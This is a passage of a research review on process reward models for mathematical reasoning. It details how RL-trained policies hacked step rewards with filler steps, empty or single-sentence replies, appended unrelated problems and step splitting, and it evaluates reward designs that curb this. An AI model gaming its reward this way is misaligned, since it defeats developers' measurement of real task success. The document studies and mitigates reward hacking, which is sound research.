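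The most direct test of whether PRMs inherit the errors in their labels would be to train the same base model on the same solutions with different labels. Xie and colleagues came close when they compared a PRM trained on raw rollout labels with one trained after a judge had discounted rollouts that corrected an error in the step. On OlympiadBench, the share of errors located rose from 12.6% to 22.5%, while the share of sound solutions accepted barely changed, from 60.1% to 61.2%. We would expect this pattern if PRMs inherit label errors, because the judge removes false positives but doesn't fix the labels of correct steps from which the completer fails.

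In one of their examples, a solution step treats 481 as prime, although it equals 13 × 37. The PRM trained on raw labels scored this step 88.9 out of 100, and the one trained on filtered labels scored it 42.6. The comparison doesn't show why the first score was so high. The PRM might have relied on a phrase or the tidy layout, or it might have learned that completers often recover from this kind of mistake.

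One could test this by adding the suspected phrase to wrong steps, or removing it, and comparing how much each PRM's score changes. The comparison should include a third PRM, trained on clean labels with enough random flips to match the error rate of the raw labels. If the PRM trained on raw labels rewards the phrase much more than the other two do, text-dependent label errors are the likely cause. If all three reward it equally, the cause is more likely to be the solutions or the base model.

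## What policies do when trained against step rewards

Several teams have observed policies exploiting PRMs during reinforcement learning. They have much less evidence that errors in Monte Carlo labels cause this, because policies also exploit PRMs trained on other kinds of labels.

### Filler steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave an early and detailed report in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO, rewarding it for correct final answers and for the PRM's score at the end of each step. The PRM's training data were unfiltered hard labels from eight rollouts per step by Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The table gives the policy's accuracy on MATH.

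| Reward | Accuracy | Measured after |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% | – |
| Answer check | 30.6% | 5 epochs |
| Answer check and ORM | 30.6% | 5 epochs |
| Answer check and PRM | 11.2% | 1 epoch |
| Answer check and normalised PRM | 29.7% | 2 epochs |
| Answer check and normalised PRM | 12.4% | 5 epochs |

Adding the PRM's scores left the policy less than half as accurate as before training. Normalising the step scores, as *DeepSeekMath* does, only delayed the decline. The ORM neither helped nor hurt, probably because it estimates what the answer check already measures exactly.

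The policy learned to write many very short steps. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it began with "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula", which scored between 0.96 and 0.98. Later steps were just an emoji or a single word such as "ready" or "nothing", and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. None of the steps that Gao and colleagues print contains a calculation.

The way the reward was added up explains most of this. A right answer was worth 5 and each step was worth its PRM score, so apart from the penalty for drifting away from the reference model, a solution with $T$ steps earned

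$$R = 5\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{right answer}] + \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

A correct solution with eight steps that each score 0.95 earns 12.6, while the solution with the emoji earned 146.42. Six filler steps at 0.95 add more reward than a right answer does, and because PRM scores are never negative, even the step "nothing" adds a little. Gao and colleagues confirmed this without any training by appending nonsense steps to a reference solution or repeating one of its steps. Both changes raised the total reward far above that of the original.

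Better labels would not have removed the incentive to add such steps. "Understand pattern" is not false, and a completer can solve the problem about as easily after it as before, so both step correctness and step value would give it a positive score. The policy that kept rephrasing the problem in Setlur and colleagues' experiments was producing the same kind of step. Gao and colleagues' PRM gave the emoji and stray words low scores, but even a low positive score increases the summed reward. When they kept the PRM but changed how its scores entered the reward, accuracy no longer collapsed.

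This kind of PRM does not always ruin training. Wang and colleagues had earlier used similar labels and also rewarded every step, and their policies became more accurate.

### Scores that barely react to bad logic

Gao and colleagues still rewarded their policy for right answers, whereas Tiwari and colleagues trained theirs on PRM scores alone. Before training, Tiwari and colleagues tested two PRMs on edited solutions from ProcessBench. GPT-4o wrote the edits and checked whether each had the intended effect, and the researchers inspected the cases where a score changed by more than 0.5. The table shows the average change in score.

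| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork PRM, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Add a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Pair the solution with another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs correctly ignored changes in wording, but they responded much less consistently to damaged logic. Qwen's PRM gave some solutions with a false assumption the lowest possible score but barely changed its scores for many others. On average, these assumptions hardly affected the scores from Skywork's PRM. In separate adversarial tests, a smaller Skywork PRM was far easier to fool than either of the 7B models.

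Some details make the comparison between the two PRMs uncertain. According to the paper's text, Skywork's PRM reliably penalised solutions paired with the wrong question and Qwen's mostly failed to, but the averages slightly favour Qwen's. The false assumptions are also less damaging than they sound. In the printed example, the edit adds the assumption that two numbers are both greater than 20 and leaves the rest of the solution unchanged. Tiwari and colleagues describe Skywork's PRM as a forecast of success and use only its score at the last step. If the later steps never use the assumption, there is little reason for that score to fall.

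Qwen's PRM gave much lower scores when the numbers in the question no longer matched those in the solution, although the solution was as fluent as before. Their conclusion that current PRMs detect fluent text rather than verify reasoning is therefore too strong for this model. However, solutions with serious faults still kept high scores often enough for a policy to find them.

### Training on the PRM alone

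Tiwari and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME. With Skywork's 1.5B PRM as the reward model, the policy learned to write elaborate but incorrect solutions. Its average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while its accuracy peaked at 3 to 4%.

With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy gave the same reply to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

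This reply makes sense because Tiwari and colleagues define a solution's reward for Qwen's PRM as the lowest score of any step. The opening sentence contains no error, so the PRM correctly scores it highly. Further steps can lower the minimum but can't raise it. Since the reward has no term for solving the problem, stopping there is the best strategy available to a policy that can't solve it.

Skywork's PRM needs a different explanation, because its last-step score is supposed to predict success and should have been low. To find out what the PRM was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to the 2025 AIME without changing the mathematics, then scored them again.

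| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| From the policy before training | 0.246 |
| From the trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |
| From the trained policy, as written | 0.641 |

Training had raised the reward by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that gain:

$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%$$

Tiwari and colleagues therefore attribute 43% of the gain to style. They call the other 57% the content component. This is hardly evidence of better reasoning, because accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero. The content component could come from anything that rewording preserves, such as the number of steps or the use of formulas that look relevant.

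The test has no control that scores reworded solutions from the untrained policy. If rewording also lowered their reward, it would explain part of the effect. In the earlier tests, rewording lowered the reward by only 0.02 on average, so it probably does not account for a drop of 0.169. However, those tests used the larger Skywork PRM and solutions by other models. If the smaller PRM is just as stable on ordinary text, the policy must have found a style that is rare in the ProcessBench solutions, and a test on a fixed set of solutions would have missed the weakness.

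The low accuracies are weaker evidence against the PRM than they seem, because a 1.5B model can solve almost no AIME problems to begin with. It had little accuracy to lose and very few correct solutions for training to reinforce, so even a good PRM might have failed to teach it competition mathematics. Under the stricter definition in *Correlated Proxies*, which requires the policy to end up worse than it started, the Skywork run might not count as reward hacking, whereas the PRM run of Gao and colleagues clearly does. Most developers would also include an answer check wherever they have reference answers. The experiment is best read as evidence that PRM scores can rise almost to their maximum without any gain in accuracy, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

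### Appended problems, extra steps and single steps

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, started from a stronger policy and a more accurate PRM, but their policy still learned three exploits. Their PRM is generative. It marks each step correct or incorrect and also judges the solution as a whole. To label the steps, they used Qwen3-32B instead of rollouts or human annotators. It checked every solution 16 times, and the majority verdict on each step became the label. These labels agreed with the team's own annotations on 89% of 788 steps.

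The first exploit appeared when the reward was the PRM's final verdict and nothing restricted the format of the solution. The policy learned to attempt the given problem and then append an unrelated one that it could solve. In one problem, the correct answer was a walking time of 204 minutes. The policy answered 2.5, then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2 and received the full reward of 1.0. The average reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, and accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME fell almost to zero.

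Rahman and colleagues trained an ORM on final verdicts alone, and it also collapsed, though not until about training step 400. Its training used no step labels, so this kind of collapse can occur without errors in them.

The second exploit came from a reward that mixed the verdict with the share of correct steps. If the PRM marks $k$ of $n$ steps as correct and $y$ is its verdict (1 or 0), the solution earns

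$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

A solution with three correct steps and one wrong one gets 0.30 from the first term. If the policy splits the three correct steps into fifteen, it gets 0.375 without correcting the wrong one. At training step 80, the policy solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps. By step 270, it used 39 steps for the same problem, including separate lines stating what it would consider next. Both solutions reached the right answer, so in this case the exploit mostly added unnecessary text. But this formula produced the least accurate of the four policies compared.

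Solutions grew even longer under a formula that withheld credit wherever the PRM's rating of a step conflicted with its rating of the whole solution. The PRM flagged fewer errors as solutions got longer, so longer solutions lost less credit.

A third formula had the opposite effect. It divided each step's reward by the number of steps, so five correct steps earned 0.2 each and a single correct step earned 1. Both totals were 1, but the formula then subtracted the group's average step reward from every step, so a five-step solution lost that average five times and a one-step solution lost it once. The policy learned to put its whole solution in one step.

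All three exploits involved the same PRM or close relatives of it, and each took a form that followed from the reward formula. Training became stable when Rahman and colleagues required exactly one answer with nothing after it and used only the PRM's final verdict. The PRM was then a useful reward despite its imperfect labels. The resulting policy averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one trained on the answer check.

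### PRMs trained on human labels

If rollout errors were the main cause of exploitation, a PRM trained on human labels should be much harder to exploit. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (*Stop Summation*, 2025) trained such a PRM on PRM800K. Its F1 on ProcessBench was 57.5, slightly higher than that of the Qwen team's PRM800K model. They then used it as the reward for training Qwen2.5 policies with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

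When the reward was the sum of the scores for each reasoning step, the run collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the policy's average accuracy on five benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. It had learned to describe how it would approach a problem and then stop.

An invented example shows how this can happen. The scores of this PRM can be negative. Suppose a solution has three planning steps that score +0.8 each and three calculation steps that score −0.2 each because they contain a mistake. Training credits each step with the sum of scores from that step to the end:

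| Step | Score | Sum from this step on |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Plan 2 | +0.8 | +1.0 |
| Plan 3 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Calculation 1 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Calculation 2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Calculation 3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Training makes the planning more likely and the calculation less likely, even though the answer is wrong. Each score in the table is reasonable, but adding them up causes this problem.

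Cheng and colleagues therefore based the reward on the lowest-scoring step, which the next section examines. The policy improved at first, but at training step 270 the PRM's reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had begun to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. Every run that relied on the PRM alone eventually showed reward hacking.

They attribute this to the PRM scoring each step from only the text up to that point, without information about whether anything follows. "Thank you." is odd as the first line of a solution, but it isn't a mathematical error, and the score doesn't reflect that the solution ends there. The opening sentence that Qwen's PRM rewarded is a similar case.

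The policy also exploited the baseline, the expected reward that training subtracts from the actual reward. One version of the baseline penalised solutions for having more steps, so the policy began to write solutions as a single, extremely long step.

Cheng and colleagues thus explain each exploit without referring to label errors. But they did not vary the labels, so they can't rule out that some pattern in PRM800K contributed. For example, annotators may have rarely seen empty or irrelevant steps, so the PRM may not have learned to score them low.

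### The same solutions with different labels

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* varied the labels. It trained two PRMs from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same PRM800K solutions. The supervised PRM learned from the human labels. The unsupervised PRM was trained without labels and rewarded for choosing error positions that the original model rated as plausible when it assessed several solutions together.

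The two PRMs were about equally good at choosing among eight solutions, with average accuracies of 60.0% and 60.1%, but the results differed greatly when each was the only reward in reinforcement learning. Training used the method of Cheng and colleagues, in which the lowest step score dominates, and each combination was run three times for up to 532 iterations.

| Policy | Supervised PRM | Unsupervised PRM |
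|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hacked within 50 iterations | No hacking seen |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Hacked after several hundred | No hacking seen |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hacked at about 30 | Hacked at about 100 |

The policies that hacked the supervised PRM produced empty or nearly empty replies, which received a reward of about 0.65. Some later switched to continuing the prompt's instructions, for instance with advice on when to put a box around the answer. Qwen2.5-7B exploited the unsupervised PRM by writing one correct step and stopping. When asked to solve |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote only the two cases, 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3, and the PRM gave this a score of 0.99.

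The difference could have come from the labels or from the unusual training method. To separate the two, the team had the unsupervised PRM label the PRM800K solutions, then trained a third PRM on those labels with ordinary supervised training. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B against this third PRM, the policy still hacked the reward, but it wrote a full solution as one long step instead of giving empty replies. In the printed example, the answer is correct. The team concludes that the type of hacking a PRM is prone to depends mainly on the pattern of its labels.

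This is the best available evidence that labels affect exploitation, though it comes from a single policy model. Judged against the human annotations in PRM800K, relabelling must have introduced many errors, because the unsupervised PRM located the first error in only 33% of the faulty solutions and accepted only 65% of the correct ones. Yet the exploit became milder, so the result doesn't support the idea that noisier labels lead to more exploitation. Which steps the labels favour may matter more than how many labels are wrong. The team doesn't identify the pattern in the human labels that led to high rewards for empty replies.

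### Are Monte Carlo errors the cause?

Monte Carlo errors are not necessary for exploitation. The runs so far cover several sources of labels and several ways of turning step scores into a reward:

| Source of the PRM's labels | What the reward depended on | What the policy wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | Sum of step scores, plus answer check | Filler steps |
| Rollouts, filtered by a judge model | Lowest step score | One opening sentence |
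| Votes of a judge model | Verdict on the whole solution | An unrelated solved problem |
| Votes of a judge model | Verdict and share of correct steps | Many small steps |
| Human annotators | Sum of step scores | Plans without solutions |
| Human annotators | Mainly the lowest step score | Empty or irrelevant replies |
| Unsupervised PRM | Mainly the lowest step score | The whole solution in one step |

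The policy's behavior (third column) depends more on how step scores are turned into a reward (second column) than on the labels (first column). Policies write more high-scoring steps when those steps add to the reward, and as few steps as possible when the worst step decides it. The last two rows show that the labels also matter, but the policy exploited the reward in every case.

The table leaves out the Skywork PRM because the origin of its labels is unclear. Skywork's model cards for its PRMs list the base models and benchmark results but not how the steps were labelled. If the PRM forecasts success, as Tiwari and colleagues state, its labels may well have come from rollouts, but this is too uncertain to attribute the 43% to Monte Carlo errors. The cards also describe ranking solutions by their average step score, while Tiwari and colleagues rewarded the last step's score, so the policy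 may have exploited the PRM in a role its developers had not tested.

Of these PRMs, then, only the one that Gao and colleagues built is documented as having been trained on unfiltered rollout labels. The main exploit of that PRM would have worked even if the labels had been perfect. So although their results are good evidence that the policy exploited the PRM, they do little to show that label noise was the cause.

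Monte Carlo errors could still make exploitation worse. *SCAN* reports that models quickly overfit the noisy samples in Monte Carlo data. A PRM that has memorised wrong labels will overrate some text, and a policy may come across that text. Systematic errors, like those in the previous section's phrase example, could worsen exploitation even more.

Two experiments with other kinds of reward model make this plausible. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) compares reward models for general instructions, trained either on clean labels or on labels with 25% random noise. A separate reward model was the standard for true quality. When the trained models were used to select from more candidates, true quality eventually fell in some cases. This happened even with clean labels, but was more pronounced with noisy labels and with smaller training sets.

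That pattern fits the earlier point that selection favours overrated answers even when errors are random, since small, noisy datasets make individual scores less precise. The experiment is the closest to a test that varies only label noise, but it used random noise instead of rollout errors and selected among finished answers instead of training a policy.

In the other experiment, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did train policies, using a reward based on grading criteria with known biases planted in it. When the reward favoured certain wording or self-praise, policies learned to exploit the bias on both datasets. The biased reward kept rising while the clean reward fell or levelled off. Hacking began much sooner for some biases than for others. In two other settings, policies did not exploit the planted bias, and the researchers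 tentatively suggest this was because the behaviour it favoured was rare.

A systematic error in the reward can therefore cause hacking by itself, if the policy produces the favoured behaviour often enough for training to reinforce it. Self-correction phrases such as "let me check this" are a reasonable place to look for such an error in rollout labels, since reasoning models write them often. Nobody has yet shown that rollout labels make a PRM overrate these phrases and that a policy then learns to exploit the error.

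No published experiment seems to have changed only the errors in Monte Carlo labels and then trained policies against the resulting PRMs. This would not be hard to do, because Xie and colleagues already have PRMs trained on the same solutions with raw labels and with labels corrected for rollouts that fix an error in the step. Someone could train the same policy against each PRM with the same reward formula. A second pair of PRMs, trained on soft labels from eight and from 64 rollouts, would test the effect of sampling variance separately.

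The choice of reward formula would matter a lot. If filler steps or an empty reply can raise the reward, both policies will probably learn to produce those first, and the run will collapse before the label errors have any effect. With a formula that prevents this, the researchers could compare how fast PRM reward and accuracy diverge for each policy, and which false steps each policy writes. If rollout errors cause the divergence, the policy trained against the raw-label PRM should write more of the false steps that completers usually repair.

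## Which reward designs reduce exploitation

The exploits in the previous section depended heavily on the formula that turned step scores into a reward. Several teams have tested whether changing this formula stops an exploit when the PRM and its labels stay the same. A better formula usually stops the exploit it targets, but it doesn't make the PRM's scores more accurate. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* lists credit assignment as only one of several biases behind reward hacking, alongside length, position and unfamiliar text. Other designs therefore change what the reward model learns, update it during training or do without it.

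### One extra step

Suppose a PRM scores the three steps of a solution 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The policy then adds a fourth step that restates the third and also scores 0.9. The last column of the table shows the reward for a reply of one harmless sentence that scores 0.9.

| Rule | Three steps | With the restatement | One harmless sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.2 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Mean | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.9 |
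| Minimum | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Total of differences (last score minus first) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The restatement raises the sum by almost a full point and the mean slightly. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes the same problem in other reinforcement learning tasks, where a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer attempts. The restatement doesn't change the minimum, but the minimum is highest when the response stops after one safe sentence. The total of differences favours neither the restatement nor stopping early, but only because the restatement scores the same as the step before it. If the restatement scored 0.95, the total would rise to 0.35.

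### Clipping and differences

Gao and colleagues, whose policy had learned to write filler steps, proposed two changes to the step rewards. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and caps the result at zero:

$$r_t^{\text{clip}} = \min(r_t - \eta,\; 0)$$

With a threshold of 0.8, the three steps get −0.2, −0.1 and 0, and the restatement adds nothing. Delta pays each step the difference between its own score and the next one's:

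$$r_t^{\text{delta}} = \begin{cases} r_t - r_{t+1} & \text{if } t < T-1 \\ r_t & \text{if } t = T-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } t = T \end{cases}$$

The last step gets no PRM reward because the answer check already covers it. The other terms cancel, so the step rewards always add up to the first step's score. In the example, the rewards are −0.1, 0.7 and 0 without the restatement and −0.1, −0.2, 0.9 and 0 with it, and both sets add up to 0.6.

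However, training usually credits a step with the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, not with the total for the solution. In the four-step version, these sums are 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 0, so every step except the last is credited with its own score. If the policy can continue with either a calculation that scores 0.7 or a restatement that scores 0.9, and both lead to the right answer equally often, Delta still favours the restatement. Delta stops filler from raising the credit of earlier steps, but it doesn't remove the preference for safe steps over useful ones.

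Gao and colleagues first tested the changes on solutions with repeated or meaningless steps, and both limited the reward for them. Two simpler fixes did not work reliably. With enough repetitions of the final sentence, dividing by the number of steps or charging a fixed penalty per step still ranked the padded solution above the original. They then trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with each reward and measured its accuracy on MATH, both with greedy decoding and with random sampling:

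| Reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Answer check and raw PRM scores (after one epoch) | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Answer check and Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Answer check and Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Answer check, Clip and Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

Both changes prevented the collapse, but training with both was only slightly better than training with the answer check alone. Across six policies with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, Clip and Delta together raised greedy accuracy by an average of 0.4 points and sampled accuracy by 1.2 points, and one policy's greedy accuracy fell. Errors in the PRM's labels may be one reason it helped so little once padding was no longer rewarded, but most of these policies were already strong on MATH, which left less room for improvement.

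### Crediting the worst step

People who use a PRM for best-of-N often rank solutions by their lowest step score, while reinforcement learning normally adds the scores up. Cheng and colleagues see this mismatch as the main cause of PRM hacking. Their method, PURE, also trains on the minimum. If step $w$ has the lowest score, the credit for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} r_w & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

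The rule also penalizes the steps before the worst one because they led to it. In the previous section's example of a policy that planned without solving, the planning steps received credit of up to +1.8 although the calculation was wrong. Under this rule they get −0.2, so the policy no longer benefits from planning alone. However, the rule loses part of the benefit of step scores, since correct steps before an error get the same penalty as the error.

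PURE implements the rule by reweighting the scores, so that existing training code can still add them up:

$$r_t^* = \frac{\exp(-r_t/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{T}\exp(-r_j/\tau)}\; r_t$$

As the temperature $\tau$ approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest score. Cheng and colleagues used $\tau = 0.1$. At that temperature, padding still raises the total slightly, from 0.636 to 0.645 for the restatement in the example.

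Summing the step rewards made training collapse early, even when the team added an answer check for a tenth of the problems. Taking their minimum instead, with the same PRM, kept training stable for more than 200 steps.

Even with the minimum, the policy eventually gave empty replies. Checking the answers to 800 of the 8,000 training problems prevented this in the main runs and gave the best results. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks, using the best saved checkpoint of each run.

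| Policy | Before training | PRM only | Answer check only | PRM and 10% checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The five-point lead over the answer check for Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes almost entirely from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where accuracy was 82.5%, compared with 60.0% for the answer check. The lead averages 0.6 points on the other four benchmarks. The other two policies gained 3.8 and 2.7 points, and their gains depended less on a single benchmark.

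Checking final answers doesn't always prevent exploitation either. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's scores, training collapsed at step 365. The policy had begun to write long, repetitive solutions that the answer check accepted, and accuracy plummeted within five updates. Withholding the reward from solutions flagged by a repetition detector hardly helped, because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed. The PRM didn't penalise the repetition either, because its training data contained no examples of it.

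The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) combines the two explanations for PRM hacking, arguing that PRM scores are imperfect and that adding them up amplifies their errors. If a PRM overrates each of ten steps by 0.1, the sum of the scores is too high by 1, but the minimum is too high by only 0.1. The same label errors can therefore do more harm when the reward is the sum of the step scores than when it is the minimum.

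### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping means adding a second reward to speed up learning. Potential-based shaping is a form of it that cannot change which policy is best. The potential $\Phi(s_t)$ can be any score for the solution up to step $t$, including a PRM's. Each step earns the change in potential:

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, usually 1 for language models. With that value, the intermediate terms cancel, as they do for progress rewards, and a solution of $T$ steps earns

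$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} F_t = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If every finished solution has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term depends only on the question, so shaping shifts the total reward of every solution to that question by the same amount. The policy with the highest average outcome reward so remains the best, however wrong the PRM is. Ng, Harada and Russell proved the general result in 1999. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that later work added the condition on finished solutions and showed that the potential may change during training.

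If the question in the example has a potential of 0.5, the original solution earns 0.1, 0.1 and −0.7, because finishing takes the potential from 0.7 to zero. The padded solution earns 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and −0.9. Both add up to −0.5, as does the single harmless sentence.

This protection limits what the PRM can contribute. The shaping rewards from step $t$ onwards add up to $-\Phi(s_{t-1})$, which depends only on earlier steps, so they leave the average policy update unchanged when training uses the full sum. The policy therefore can't gain by padding its solutions or exploiting spurious features in the PRM's scores. An accurate potential can make the updates less noisy, but it can't train the policy to favor sound reasoning over a lucky guess, because false reasoning that reaches the right answer still receives the full outcome reward.

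The condition on finished solutions is easy to violate. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) applies shaping to GRPO with one reward per solution, and the shaping terms add up to a learned model's score for the finished response. This total varies between solutions, so the standard proof doesn't cover it without further restrictions. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) recommends that designers who shape rewards with a language model either use the potential-based form or justify departing from it.

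Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, adapted two related methods to PRMs. Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) subtracts the solution's average step score from each step:

$$F'_t = F_t - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} F_j$$

The adjusted scores add up to zero, so the total reward equals the outcome reward. The other method, ADOPS, adjusts the step rewards only as much as necessary. It lowers the step rewards of a solution with a wrong answer until the solution's total is below that of the best correct solution, and raises the step rewards of correct solutions that would otherwise fall behind.

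The comparison used about 84,000 stored solutions to 5,750 questions, with each step labelled +1 or −1. When the raw labels were summed, 3.2% of all solutions were wrong and had the highest total reward for their question, and another 7.4% were right and had the highest total. About 30% of the top solutions were wrong. With Delta, the corresponding shares of all solutions were 13.5% and 51.6%. With GRM and ADOPS, no wrong solution had the highest total.

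The result for Delta probably looks worse than it is. Delta's total reward depends only on the first step's label and the outcome, so many solutions tie for the highest reward. If all the stored solutions to a question are wrong, a wrong one can still have the highest reward, but that doesn't mean Delta rewards wrong answers more than right ones.

The zero for GRM follows from its formula, and Forbes and colleagues did not train a policy with it. In training, GRM could have a problem similar to Delta's. In the four-step example, the adjusted scores are −0.175, −0.075, +0.125 and +0.125. If the algorithm credits each step only with rewards from that step onwards, the final restatement gets +0.125. Potential-based shaping avoids this because the sum of its rewards from any step onwards depends only on what came before that step.

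### Tying step scores to the outcome

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, kept the rollout labels but changed what the reward model predicts. Their method, Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), estimates the probability $h(t)$ that step $t$ is the first from which the solution can no longer reach the right answer. The probability that the solution is still on track after step $t$ is then

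$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\bigl(1 - h(k)\bigr)$$

and the reward for the step is $\log(1 - h(t))$. For example, if $h$ is 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40 for three steps, the rewards are −0.05, −0.11 and −0.51. They add up to −0.67, which is the logarithm of $S(3) = 0.51$. A filler step can't raise the total because no step ever earns more than zero.

The training data come from Math-Shepherd. The loss raises $S(T)$ for solutions with a right answer and lowers it for solutions with a wrong one. For wrong-answer solutions, it also trains the model to predict where the rollout labels place the first error. Tying the loss to the outcome limits how much the model depends on the rollout labels, because they are used only when the answer is wrong.

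Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained a standard PRM and a model that ranks steps against each other (PQM) on the same data, then used each as the only reward for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With either one, the policy's reward rose quickly, but its solutions became long and repetitive and its accuracy fell. With CRM, accuracy kept improving. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks, calculated from the published scores. PURE is Cheng and colleagues' worst-step method, and PRIME is described in the next part.

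| Reward | Without an answer check | With an answer check |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check alone | – | 43.7 |
| Standard PRM | 36.9 | – |
| PQM | 36.6 | – |
| PURE | 42.2 | 46.7 |
| PRIME | – | 44.5 |
| CRM | 48.5 | 49.7 |

The standard PRM and CRM learned from the same rollout labels, so errors in those labels don't make this kind of hacking inevitable. Part of the difference may come from summing the scores. If the team added up the standard PRM's scores as it did CRM's, a policy could have raised its reward by adding steps with positive scores, which CRM never gives. Some of CRM's lead is also uncertain, because CRM alone solved 43.3% of the 30 AIME 2024 problems but only 33.3% with an answer check added. Without that benchmark, CRM alone still leads the answer check by about three points.

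Another experiment varied how much of the data taught the model where the first error was. A Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reward model then chose among solutions to the MATH-500 problems:

| Error locations used | Best of 8 | Best of 32 | Best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.0% | 41.6% | 38.2% |
| 10% | 52.4% | 50.6% | 47.6% |
| 50% | 54.4% | 57.2% | 55.0% |
| 100% | 53.0% | 56.6% | 56.6% |

As the number of candidates grew, accuracy fell when the reward model was trained without error locations and rose when it was trained with all of them. The fall would be expected if selection increasingly favoured overrated solutions. Noisy step labels therefore made this reward model harder to exploit than outcome labels alone did, which is evidence against the idea that rollout labels mainly create weaknesses.

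CRM is described as potential-based shaping with $\log S(t)$ as the potential, but the potential of a finished solution is $\log S(T)$ rather than zero. Without an answer check, the total reward is just the reward model's estimate of success, so the policy can gain reward by writing any text that the model overrates. In principle, a single safe sentence would also earn nearly the maximum reward, unless the reward model recognised that a reply without an answer fails. The policy in the published run did not learn this exploit.

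### Updating the reward model during training

A PRM can also become outdated as the policy it judges changes during training. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore updates the reward model at every training step. Labeling reasoning steps for each update would be too expensive, so the paper's method, PRIME, needs only the checked answers that training already uses.

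PRIME's reward model is a language model $\pi_\phi$, and the reward for each token compares its probability under $\pi_\phi$ with that under a fixed reference model:

$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

With $\beta = 0.05$, a token gets a reward of 0.035 if $\pi_\phi$ assigns it twice the probability that the reference model does. The token rewards add up to a score for the whole solution, and training adjusts $\pi_\phi$ so that this score predicts whether the answer is right. The result is an ORM that also gives a reward for every token.

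At each training step in PRIME, the policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, and a program checks the answers. PRIME drops problems that were too easy or too hard, then updates the reward model and the policy on the rest. To compute the policy's advantage, it takes the token rewards and the outcome reward, subtracts from each the average for the other solutions to the same problem, and combines the results.

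Cui and colleagues started from a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. After 240 steps, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for the outcome reward alone. The size of the lead depends on the checkpoint, since PRIME averaged 36.8% at step 80 and 36.5% at step 160. The team also compared a fixed reward model with ones that were updated, and concluded that updating was essential. A reward model that started as a copy of the policy worked better than one with extra training beforehand.

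Later comparisons found less benefit. Cheng and colleagues report that PRIME beat training on the answer check by 0.6 points, and Zhang, Shan and colleagues report a lead of 0.9. Rahman and colleagues report that PRIME was 0.3 points behind. These comparisons don't always use the same training data, so they can't rule out an advantage for PRIME, but they suggest that a four-point lead is unusual.

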